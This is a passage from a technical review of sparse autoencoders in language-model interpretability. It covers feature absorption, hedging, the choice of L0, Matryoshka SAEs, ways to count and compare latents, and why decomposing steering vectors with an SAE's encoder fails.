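In an SAE for layer 3, the main latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters, while removing any other latent had little effect. When Chanin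 and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The language model was therefore using the "starts with S" part of a latent that would normally be labelled "short".

To measure how often this happens, they counted a token as a case of absorption if it met four conditions:

- The probe identified the first letter correctly.
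- None of the SAE's main latents for that letter fired. A letter could have several, such as separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L, so that ordinary splitting wouldn't count.
- The latent with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
- That latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0, measured as a change in the correct letter's score relative to the average of the others.

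The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0.

The cosine threshold is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.021. The test on the model's answer is much stronger evidence, but it undercounts absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

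It is less clear how far these results extend beyond spelling. Every word has a first letter, so any latent for a specific word could absorb a first-letter feature, and few other features cover so many more specific ones. But a researcher who wants a latent to detect deception can't assume that it will fire on every kind of deception, particularly if some kinds have their own latents.

### Composed features

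A sparsity penalty can favour combined directions even when the features have no hierarchy. Suppose every input shows one colour (red or blue) and one shape (triangle or square), each with its own perpendicular direction and a strength of 1. A dictionary with one latent for each of these four properties reconstructs every input perfectly, using two active latents with a coefficient sum of 2. Replacing them with four latents for the combinations, such as "red triangle", still gives perfect reconstruction but needs only one active latent per input, with a coefficient of 1.41.

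*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* studies this effect in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network with only two hidden dimensions, using data made from pairs of features. The SAEs learned the composed features. A commenter on the post objected that the SAEs' training data contained no information about which directions the experimenters had chosen as the true ones.

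The objection is right if the two strengths in each pair always rise and fall together. In the example above, adding any vector to both colour directions and subtracting it from both shape directions would then leave every input unchanged, so no method could identify the original directions from the data. If the strengths vary separately, the planes for red triangles and red squares meet along "red", so that direction can be identified using Hillar and Sommer's argument. But the argument needs at least three dimensions, because in two dimensions both planes are the whole space. The toy experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty favours combinations, but not that the SAE missed features it could have found.

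### Hedging in SAEs that are too narrow

Removing the sparsity penalty wouldn't be enough to get correct directions, because the squared error causes a distortion of its own when a feature has no latent. Suppose an SAE has one latent, which fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Feature 2 also has strength 1 when present, but no latent. The best constant vector for the decoder is then the average of the inputs without feature 1. The constant plus the latent's decoder column should equal the average of the inputs with feature 1, so the column that minimises the squared error is the difference between the two averages:

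v₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the true directions, and P(2 | 1) is the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is. The column equals v₁ only if the two features are independent. A positive correlation adds some of feature 2 to the latent, and a negative correlation subtracts some.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. Their results follow this pattern:

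| Relation between the features | P(2 \| 1) | P(2 \| not 1) | Predicted amount of feature 2 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | About a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Some of feature 2, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of feature 2 |

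The trained latent in the second row contains slightly more of feature 2 than the formula predicts. This is probably because its encoder also includes feature 2, which makes the latent fire more strongly when both features are present. The formula does not include this effect.

A latent's direction can contain a large share of the child feature. For a latent with tied weights and no bias, the direction with the lowest squared error is 17° away from the parent if the parent occurs alone three times as often as with its child, and 40° away if those proportions are reversed. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't reduce this mixing in a hierarchy, because adding some of the child to the latent doesn't make it fire on any more inputs. It can reduce mixing between positively correlated features, because a latent that contains some of feature 2 may also fire when feature 2 occurs alone.

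With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features perfectly when they were positively or negatively correlated. When the features formed a hierarchy, adding the second latent eliminated hedging but caused absorption.

Absorption and hedging respond to SAE width in opposite ways. Absorption comes from the sparsity rule and requires latents for both the parent and the child, so it tends to get worse as the SAE gets wider. Hedging comes from the squared error and requires a feature to have no latent of its own, so it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. A researcher who chooses a smaller SAE to avoid absorption will therefore probably get more hedging. Hedging also changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in roughly the same way, whereas absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder direction and a positive component of the parent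 feature to the child latent's decoder direction.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the new latents. If an old latent's decoder direction had mixed in part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old direction should lose that part. They measured how much the old directions differed between the two SAEs within the subspace of the new latents, then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

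For example, in an SAE with 8,192 latents, one added latent fired on code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which is mainly used to link style sheets.

Chanin and colleagues attribute any such change in the decoder to hedging, but tiling could also cause one. If a new latent takes over part of an arc that an old latent covered, the old latent's best direction moves away from the new latent's, even if no separate feature was missing. The score falls as SAEs get wider, which fits hedging well, but some of the score that remains in wide SAEs could come from splitting.

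### Too low an L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if it is allowed to use too few latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so two are active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from the true directions even though it started training from them. Its latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature and none of one another. When the correlations were negative, the component of the first feature was negative too.

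The cause is much the same as in hedging. When an SAE has to leave out an active feature, the latents that fire can partly compensate by including features that usually occur with their own. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* therefore treats width and L0 as resources that can each be too scarce. Negative correlations could affect many latents. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely appear together.

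In a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, 11 features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true directions exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, but the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. The incorrect latents reconstruct better because each of the five active ones also carries parts of the features that the SAE had to leave out. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

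Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error. If the L0 is below the true value, they would reject a perfect dictionary in favour of one that mixes features. Raising the L0 later in training may not fix the mixed latents. When the L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but when it started at 20 and fell to 11, the SAE learned the correct features.

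### Choosing L0 without the true features

For language models, nobody knows the true L0, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a proxy. The method subtracts the decoder's constant vector from each activation and takes the inner product of the result with every decoder direction. It then sorts these inner products across a batch and uses the value at a chosen rank, typically about halfway down the dictionary. Most latents should be absent from any given input, so this value should be close to zero if the directions don't mix features. If they mix many features, even latents that should be absent will often have large inner products. In the toy data, the value was lowest when the autoencoder's L0 matched the true L0 of 11.

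In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the proxy's value rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200 on more than 100 classification tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma, the best L0 according to the proxy was 200 to 250, while most public SAEs with a reported L0 are below 100.

This agreement is evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but neither measure compares the decoder with the true directions. The proxy works in the toy data because the true features are perpendicular, so a correct latent has a reading of zero when its feature is absent. In a language model with superposition, even the true directions would have nonzero readings from interference, and a dictionary with smaller readings isn't necessarily closer to them. The proxy also sometimes lacked a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma,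 it stayed almost flat above an L0 of 200, so the estimate relies on the bend in the curve.

*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* concludes from a toy model that the true L0 is the only valid choice. In a language model, a single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, most inner products were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large ones appeared. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that 750 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments, detectors in Gemma Scope SAEs did best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and Chanin and colleagues found that the best value also varied by letter.

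### Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are designed to prevent absorption by making earlier latents reconstruct the activation without later ones. The latents have a fixed order, and training adds up the losses from reconstructing the activation with each of several nested groups, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary.

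Suppose the smallest group contains a latent for the parent p but none for the child c. On the input p + c, the group's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires at strength 1 and 2 if it stays off. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but it now increases the smallest group's error, which creates training pressure to keep the parent latent firing.

However, the smallest group is itself a very narrow SAE, which is the condition for hedging. Its parent latent can lower the error further by tilting towards the child. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs in *Feature Hedging* as trading absorption for hedging. Since absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, they tried to make the two cancel by giving each group's loss its own weight βₘ:

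loss = Σₘ βₘ(‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from group m and Sₘ is its sparsity penalty. The test used a toy hierarchy with one parent and three equally common children. A weight of 0.25 on the inner group and 1 on the full dictionary gave almost exactly the true features. The SAE started from the correct solution, so the test shows that training preserves those directions, not that it would find them from a random start.

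When the three children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best compromise, a weight of 0.17, the parent latent still showed slight hedging with the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest. Real parent features probably have many children with very different frequencies, so some hedging and absorption are likely to remain.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds per setting. The SAEs did best on classification with few latents, feature splitting, and removing latents to affect only one concept when each group's weight was about 0.75 times that of the next larger group. With these weights, they beat both ordinary SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs with equal weights, and also kept absorption low. But a fourth measure, which tests whether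 removing latents can separate two entangled concepts, kept improving at higher weights on the inner groups, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. Given the wrong-L0 result, the slightly higher reconstruction error that Costa and Tolooshams measured for Matryoshka SAEs is a weak reason to reject them.

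## Counting and comparing features by their decoder directions

Splitting, absorption and hedging each break the one-to-one correspondence between latents and true features. Some analyses still use an SAE's latents to estimate how many features a layer holds, or match the latents of two SAEs to find which features both have. The results can change with the SAE even if the language model stays the same.

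### Counting features with entropy

The researcher chooses how many latents a dictionary has, so Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead measure how evenly an SAE uses its latents. They compute each latent's share of the total coefficient magnitude over a sample of inputs:

pᵢ = (sum of |zᵢ| over all inputs) / (sum of |zⱼ| over all inputs and all latents j)

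The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

F = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F equals the number of latents if they all have equal shares, and is close to 1 if one latent has almost the entire share. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer.

Suppose an SAE has ten latents, each with a share of 0.1. Then H = ln 10 and F = 10. A second SAE splits one of the ten into ten equal parts, which fire on separate inputs at the original strength. There are now nine shares of 0.1 and ten of 0.01:

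H = 9 × 0.1 × ln 10 + 10 × 0.01 × ln 100 = 1.1 × ln 10

F = 10^1.1 ≈ 12.6

The measured superposition has risen by 26% although the network is unchanged. In general, splitting a latent with share p into m equal parts multiplies F by m^p. Splitting one rare feature therefore barely changes F, but splitting all ten features in this way raises it to 100. Composed features can also raise F. With three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, F is 6 for an SAE with one latent per property and 9 for an SAE with one latent per combination.

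F can't literally be the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues interpret it. Two features that sometimes occur together need two perpendicular directions to avoid interference, however rare one of them is, but F is only 1.06 if their shares are 99% and 1%. F also ignores the decoder directions, so ten copies of one direction can count as much as ten perpendicular directions.

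To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They trained an SAE with 40 latents on each, and the results had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' known weights. This is good evidence that the measure can rank networks by superposition, but it doesn't show much about whether the counts themselves are right, because multiplying every count by a constant would leave the correlation unchanged. Some evidence for the counts comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The measure gave 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting, and performance declined when the networks had fewer dimensions than these counts.

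Bereska and colleagues also checked for splitting, using a network with 64 hidden neurons and dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ = 0.01, it kept rising, which they attribute to splitting. But the network had learned a task with few discrete parts. For a feature with several dimensions, a sparsity penalty can itself favour extra latents, so a plateau on this task doesn't guarantee one on a language model.

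For one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired at least once. Bereska and colleagues give the effective count there as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, or roughly 11 to 20 features per neuron. They recommend the measure only for comparing networks analysed with identical SAE settings. Identical settings remove one source of error, but the features of two networks may still split to different degrees. They report that adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) raised the count by up to 100% on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. An SAE that split every feature of the retrained network in two would also have doubled the count.

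### Three kinds of similarity between latents

To compare two dictionaries, a researcher first has to decide when two latents count as the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three similarities between latents j and k:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine of their decoder directions, dⱼ·dₖ.
- Activation similarity compares their coefficients across inputs. It is E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²]), where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the coefficients are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.
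- Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when each latent's contribution zd is removed. It is the average inner product of the two output changes, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can give opposite results even if the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose every activation is zg, where g is a fixed unit vector and z is a varying strength. Two latents both have decoder direction g, but one fires when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ perpendicular. One latent has decoder direction g₁, the other has g₂, and both always have coefficient z, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

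These constructions specify the codes without an encoder, and training would be unlikely to produce either exactly. In the first, a ReLU latent's coefficient can't rise with z up to 2 and then drop to zero. In the second, one latent along g₁ + g₂ would be sparser. But absorption causes a milder version of the same disagreement. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", while in another the "short" latent has absorbed the more general feature. Suppose also that both features have strength 1 and that half of the inputs that start with S are "short". The two "starts with S" latents then have a decoder similarity of 1 but an activation similarity of 0.71, while the two "short" latents have a decoder similarity of 0.71 and an activation similarity of 1. The "short" latent therefore differs between the SAEs if we compare directions, but the "starts with S" latent differs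 if we compare firing.

Causal similarity combines both kinds of information. Let J be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation, a matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting change in the output. If J is the same for every input and the removed contributions are small, then

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos_M(dⱼ, dₖ)

Here cos_M is the cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ, the effects of the two directions on the output. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect, and nearly parallel ones can have opposite effects if the part they share doesn't affect the output. For instance, let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors with Ju = 0 and Jv ≠ 0. The directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of 0.98, but their cos_M is −1.

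The formula is only an approximation in a language model, because J differs between inputs and removing a latent may be a large change. The formula's first factor also makes the causal similarity of two latents zero if they never fire together, even if they would have the same effect on the output.

### Matching two dictionaries

Studies of agreement between random seeds often pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, which miscounts shared features when one SAE has split a feature. Suppose SAE A has one latent for a feature, and SAE B has three latents with the same decoder direction, each covering a third of the feature's squared strength. The activation similarity between A's latent and each of B's is √(1/3), or 0.58. With a threshold of 0.7, A's latent has no match, so the feature appears to be missing from B, even though B's three latents together represent all of it. With decoder similarity,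 A's latent matches one of the three perfectly, and the other two appear to be features that A lacks.

Suvorikova and colleagues allow one latent to have several partners. They give each latent a weight, its share of the SAE's total squared coefficients, and look for the way to move one dictionary's weights onto the other's with the least total mismatch. Each unit of weight moved between two latents adds 2 × (1 − similarity) to that total. The result, called a transport plan, is a table of how much weight moves from each latent to each latent in the other SAE. In the example, a third of the weight of A's latent moves to each of B's three. The average mismatch is still 0.85 per unit, because no single partner fires as A's latent does. In a full dictionary, other latents may also be matched to the same weight, so the plan may be less tidy.

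Their experiments use activation similarity. In the main one, they trained five TopK SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. Each SAE had only 64 latents in 64 dimensions. In one pair of SAEs, a latent that fired on "mom", "dad" and "my" had 98.75% of its weight on a single partner, but that made up only 54.76% of the partner's weight, an asymmetry that a yes-or-no match would hide.

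The average cost between SAEs was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families, and all ten pairs had the higher cost on families. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the latents' weights and the rest from changes in how they fired together. So the measured agreement between two fixed dictionaries depends on the texts used to compare them. But the difference between these two topics didn't generalise to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or a larger TinyStories model, where the confidence intervals included zero with ten seeds and 3,072 latents.

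A more consistent result from these larger models is that weak latents cause a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The weakest latents, which together made up 10% of the squared coefficients, accounted for 28–40% of the cost, while the strongest, which made up 50%, accounted for 16–29%. Counting every latent equally can therefore make two SAEs look more different than they are in their main contributions. The absolute costs call for some caution because the method's penalty spreads weight over several partners, so even comparing an SAE with itself gives a cost above zero.

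### A cosine depends on the inner product

The usual inner product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that a language model's output probabilities don't determine which inner product to use. The model computes a vector λ for the text so far and has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, leaves all these probabilities the same.

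Applying A can change the cosines between directions. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if A triples the first coordinate, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. A training loss that depends only on the model's output probabilities is the same for both versions, although the starting weights and the optimiser may still favour some coordinates.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to SAEs. If every activation x becomes Ax, the decoder directions become Ad and the encoder directions become A⁻ᵀw. The codes and the products WᵀD between encoder and decoder directions stay the same, but the decoder's Gram matrix changes from DᵀD to DᵀAᵀAD. The squared reconstruction error also changes unless A is a rotation or reflection, so an SAE trained in the new coordinates may learn a different dictionary.

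The freedom to transform vectors without changing the model's function varies across the network. Attention layers compare pairs of vectors called queries and keys, and Yao and colleagues note that one can transform these without changing the function, much as with λ and γ. The function therefore doesn't determine the cosine between two query directions. The same transformation doesn't change the model's main activations, so it gives no reason to reject cosines between directions in those activations.

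Park and colleagues choose an inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't. A causal inner product is one in which separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals little about the value of a separable one. This leads to

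⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The formula applies to directions in the space of word vectors. Decoder directions belong to the space of activations, which transforms in the opposite way, so the matching formula for them is dᵢᵀ Cov(γ) dⱼ, without the inverse.

A second option replaces the Gram matrix DᵀD with DᵀMD, where M = JᵀJ. Each entry is then (Jdᵢ)·(Jdⱼ), which measures how similarly two decoder directions affect the output. The two options coincide at the last layer if no normalisation comes between the activation and the output scores. Subtracting the average score from each word's score doesn't change the probabilities, and for these centred scores JᵀJ is Cov(γ) times the vocabulary size. At earlier layers, only the version with J applies directly, and it needs either a separate table for each input or an average over inputs.

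*The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes a related metric based on changes in the model's predicted probabilities and notes that two activations that are close in ordinary distance may be far apart in this metric. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) computes the two-by-two version of DᵀMD for pairs of directions. It discards pairs whose determinant is too low, which happens when the two effects are nearly parallel or very small.

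Finding that many concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product is weak evidence that it is the right inner product. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most contrasts that shared no language were nearly perpendicular. But Marinov and colleagues caution that rescaling by the covariance can produce this in high dimensions anyway, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The remaining overlaps in Marinov and colleagues' results are more informative, because they followed known relationships between languages.

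When a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, no inner product can make all its decoder directions perpendicular. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* nevertheless defines its inner product as one that makes all the atoms exactly perpendicular. Changing the inner product moves the overlap to other pairs of directions. The section on the Gram-matrix correction discusses whether it also changes the coefficients from that correction.

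Low overlap is also a doubtful way to compare SAEs. In the toy data of *Sparse but Wrong*, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest when the SAE had the correct L0. But this measure, like the other proxy for L0 described earlier, relies on the true features being perpendicular.

### Redundancy within one dictionary

Researchers also use cosine similarity between decoder directions to look for duplicate latents within an SAE. Zhang and Wang (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs from seven families and called two latents redundant if their decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total coefficient magnitude on an input. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. This ratio was above 1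 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

This matters for entropy-based counts because splitting the latents with the largest shares raises F the most. But in real SAEs each share is small. The ten most frequently firing latents together accounted for a median of 7.8% of the magnitude, so splitting one of them into ten would typically raise F by about 2%. A serious overcount would require splitting across much of the dictionary.

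Two latents with a high decoder cosine don't necessarily have the same function. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that in one Gemma Scope SAE, whenever a latent had a neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.97, that neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Dead latents inflate a count of latents without contributing to the codes.

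Clustering can also group latents whose directions are dissimilar. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered Mistral-7B latents by linking any two with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treating all latents connected by a chain of links as one cluster. Three directions in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120° would form a single cluster, even though the outer two have a cosine of −0.5. Dalili and Mahdavi used a different clustering method for GPT-2, so the higher redundancy they found there may be partly due to the change in method.

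Another way to measure redundancy is to compare when latents fire. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses the Jaccard index, which for two latents is the number of inputs on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. It flags about 1,700 latents in SAEs for the image model CLIP and about 700 for DINO as redundant, each with an index above 0.5 with its closest sibling in a hierarchy of latents. This measure misses duplicate latents that share a direction but fire on different inputs.

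Zhang and Wang call that pattern feature sharding when the latents also have dissimilar encoder directions. In their example, from a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and their decoder cosine is 0.74. The latents fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only seven times together, a Jaccard index of 0.019. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to activations where neither latent was active, both raised the score of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94. Causal similarity would be close to zero for this pair because the latents rarely fire together.

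The test used 18 prompts and one target word, so it shows only that the directions can act alike. It also doesn't show whether the SAE has split one feature into two latents. Definite articles and possessives are both determiners, and the language model may well represent them as two features with a shared component, like "dog" and "cat". Merging the latents would then lose the distinction between those features, while keeping them separate would count the shared component twice.

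## Decomposing vectors, steering and tracing circuits with decoder directions

Researchers also use decoder directions to write other vectors as sums of these directions, to change a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, and to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in a later one. All three uses are simplest if each latent has a separate effect. Overlap between directions makes this separation harder, and so does the encoder, because it is trained only on ordinary activations.

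### Why an SAE misreads steering vectors

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to produce more of some behaviour. They usually compute it by subtracting the average activation on texts that don't show the behaviour from the average on texts that do. The resulting vector has as many entries as an activation, so it seems natural to pass it through an SAE's encoder and read off which latents it contains.

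Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explained why this fails. They made a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 340 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but only one ends with the corrigible answer. The activations came from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and the SAE from Gemma Scope. For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features at all. Four latents were among the top five for both vectors:

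| Latent | Coefficient for the steering vector | Coefficient for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Almost all of this supposed decomposition comes from the encoder's bias. Before σ, the reading of latent i is wᵢ·x + bᵢ. If the steering vector is v = a⁺ − a⁻, then

wᵢ·v + bᵢ = (reading for a⁺) − (reading for a⁻) + bᵢ

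The bias cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, but encoding v adds it back. For latent 4888 the bias is about 86. It offsets a large negative component that ordinary activations have along this latent's direction, whatever the text is about. The subtraction that produces v removes this component, so the bias has nothing left to offset. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so the bias dominates even more. Scaling v up to a normal length makes the bias relatively smaller but doesn't restore the missing component.

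The other problem would remain even without a bias. Some features are weaker in a⁺ than in a⁻, so their coefficients in v should be negative, but the SAE can only set them to zero. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the corrigible answer.

A negative component can also show up as a positive coefficient on the wrong latent. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the non-corrigible prompts and not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector v has a negative component along its direction. That direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of latent 3517. A component of −1 along latent 14004's direction therefore has an inner product of +0.82 with latent 3517's, and the SAE gave latent 3517 a positive coefficient. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either kind of prompt, so the two latents are unlikely to represent opposite ends of one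 quantity, although latents with nearly opposite directions can.

Mayne and colleagues focused on one behaviour but report similar findings for others. Their explanation also fits earlier results they cite. Steering vectors rebuilt from an SAE's code often worked much worse than the originals, for example at making a model translate from English to Spanish, and removing latents that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

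They suggest encoding a⁺ and a⁻ separately and subtracting one code from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. They hadn't tested this, and the result inherits any absorption in the SAE. In the earlier absorption example, the code was (1, 0) for other words that start with S and (0, √2) for "short", so the difference is (−1, √2). This reconstructs the direction for "short" exactly, but anyone relying on the latents' labels would conclude that the steering vector suppresses "starts with S".

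### Training an SAE on the differences

If the encoder fails because steering vectors are unlike its training data, one solution is to train an SAE on steering vectors. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. To get many steering vectors instead of one average, they paired each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts in the same batch and subtracted the second from the first. They then trained a BatchTopK SAE with only 16 latents on these differences, with about four latents active per input. Its decoder has no constant vector, so every reconstruction is just a sum of decoder directions.

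This avoids both problems above. Training fits the encoder's bias to differences, and if the positive texts contain less of some feature, a latent can point opposite to that feature and have a positive coefficient.

The experiments covered two contrasts (medical research questions against general instructions, and unsafe against safe responses), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two layers in each. Language-model judges kept the directions that had a clear, relevant and distinct effect, which left between two and seven of the 16. Hiramatsu and colleagues then steered each model on 128 general instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each response. They scored each direction by how similar those concepts were across instructions, so a higher score means a more consistent effect.

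The learned directions were more consistent on average than the ordinary steering vector in seven of the eight settings. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the medical directions averaged 0.455, compared with 0.176 for the ordinary vector. The exception was a layer of Qwen2.5-7B where the ordinary "unsafe" vector was already narrow because it was mostly about cyberattacks. Filtering accounts for part of the advantage, since judges had already removed the vague directions. But in most settings fewer randomly chosen differences passed the same filter, and those that did were less consistent, so the SAE also seems to contribute.

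This method finds parts of a steering vector that have separate effects, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked whether the vector can be expressed in terms of an existing SAE's latents. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the effects are distinct, not that the directions are perpendicular. With only 16 latents, feature hedging is likely if the differences vary in more than 16 ways.

### How a push on one latent reaches its neighbours

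To steer with a single latent, researchers add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, x′ = x + αdᵢ. Some instead set the latent's coefficient to a chosen value α, decode, and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. This also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, x′ = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Adding αdᵢ changes the inner product with every other decoder direction dⱼ by αGᵢⱼ. Most of these cosines are small, but there are many of them. In the earlier Gemma example, the squared entries in a row of G sum to at least 7.1 on average, of which the latent itself contributes 1. The squared changes in the other inner products therefore sum, on average, to at least about six times the square of the intended change. The encoder's thresholds hide most of these changes because each one is tiny.

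However, the language model doesn't contain the SAE, so adding αdᵢ has the same effect on its output whether the dictionary has fifty latents close to dᵢ or none. The overlap Gᵢⱼ matters for steering only to the extent that dⱼ points along something that later layers use. A near-duplicate that never fires can add a large entry to G that isn't evidence of side effects, although a later section describes latents that never fire but still steer the output. The next section explains dual vectors, which can change one latent's reading without changing the readings of a chosen set of others.

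### Whether crowded latents are easier to steer

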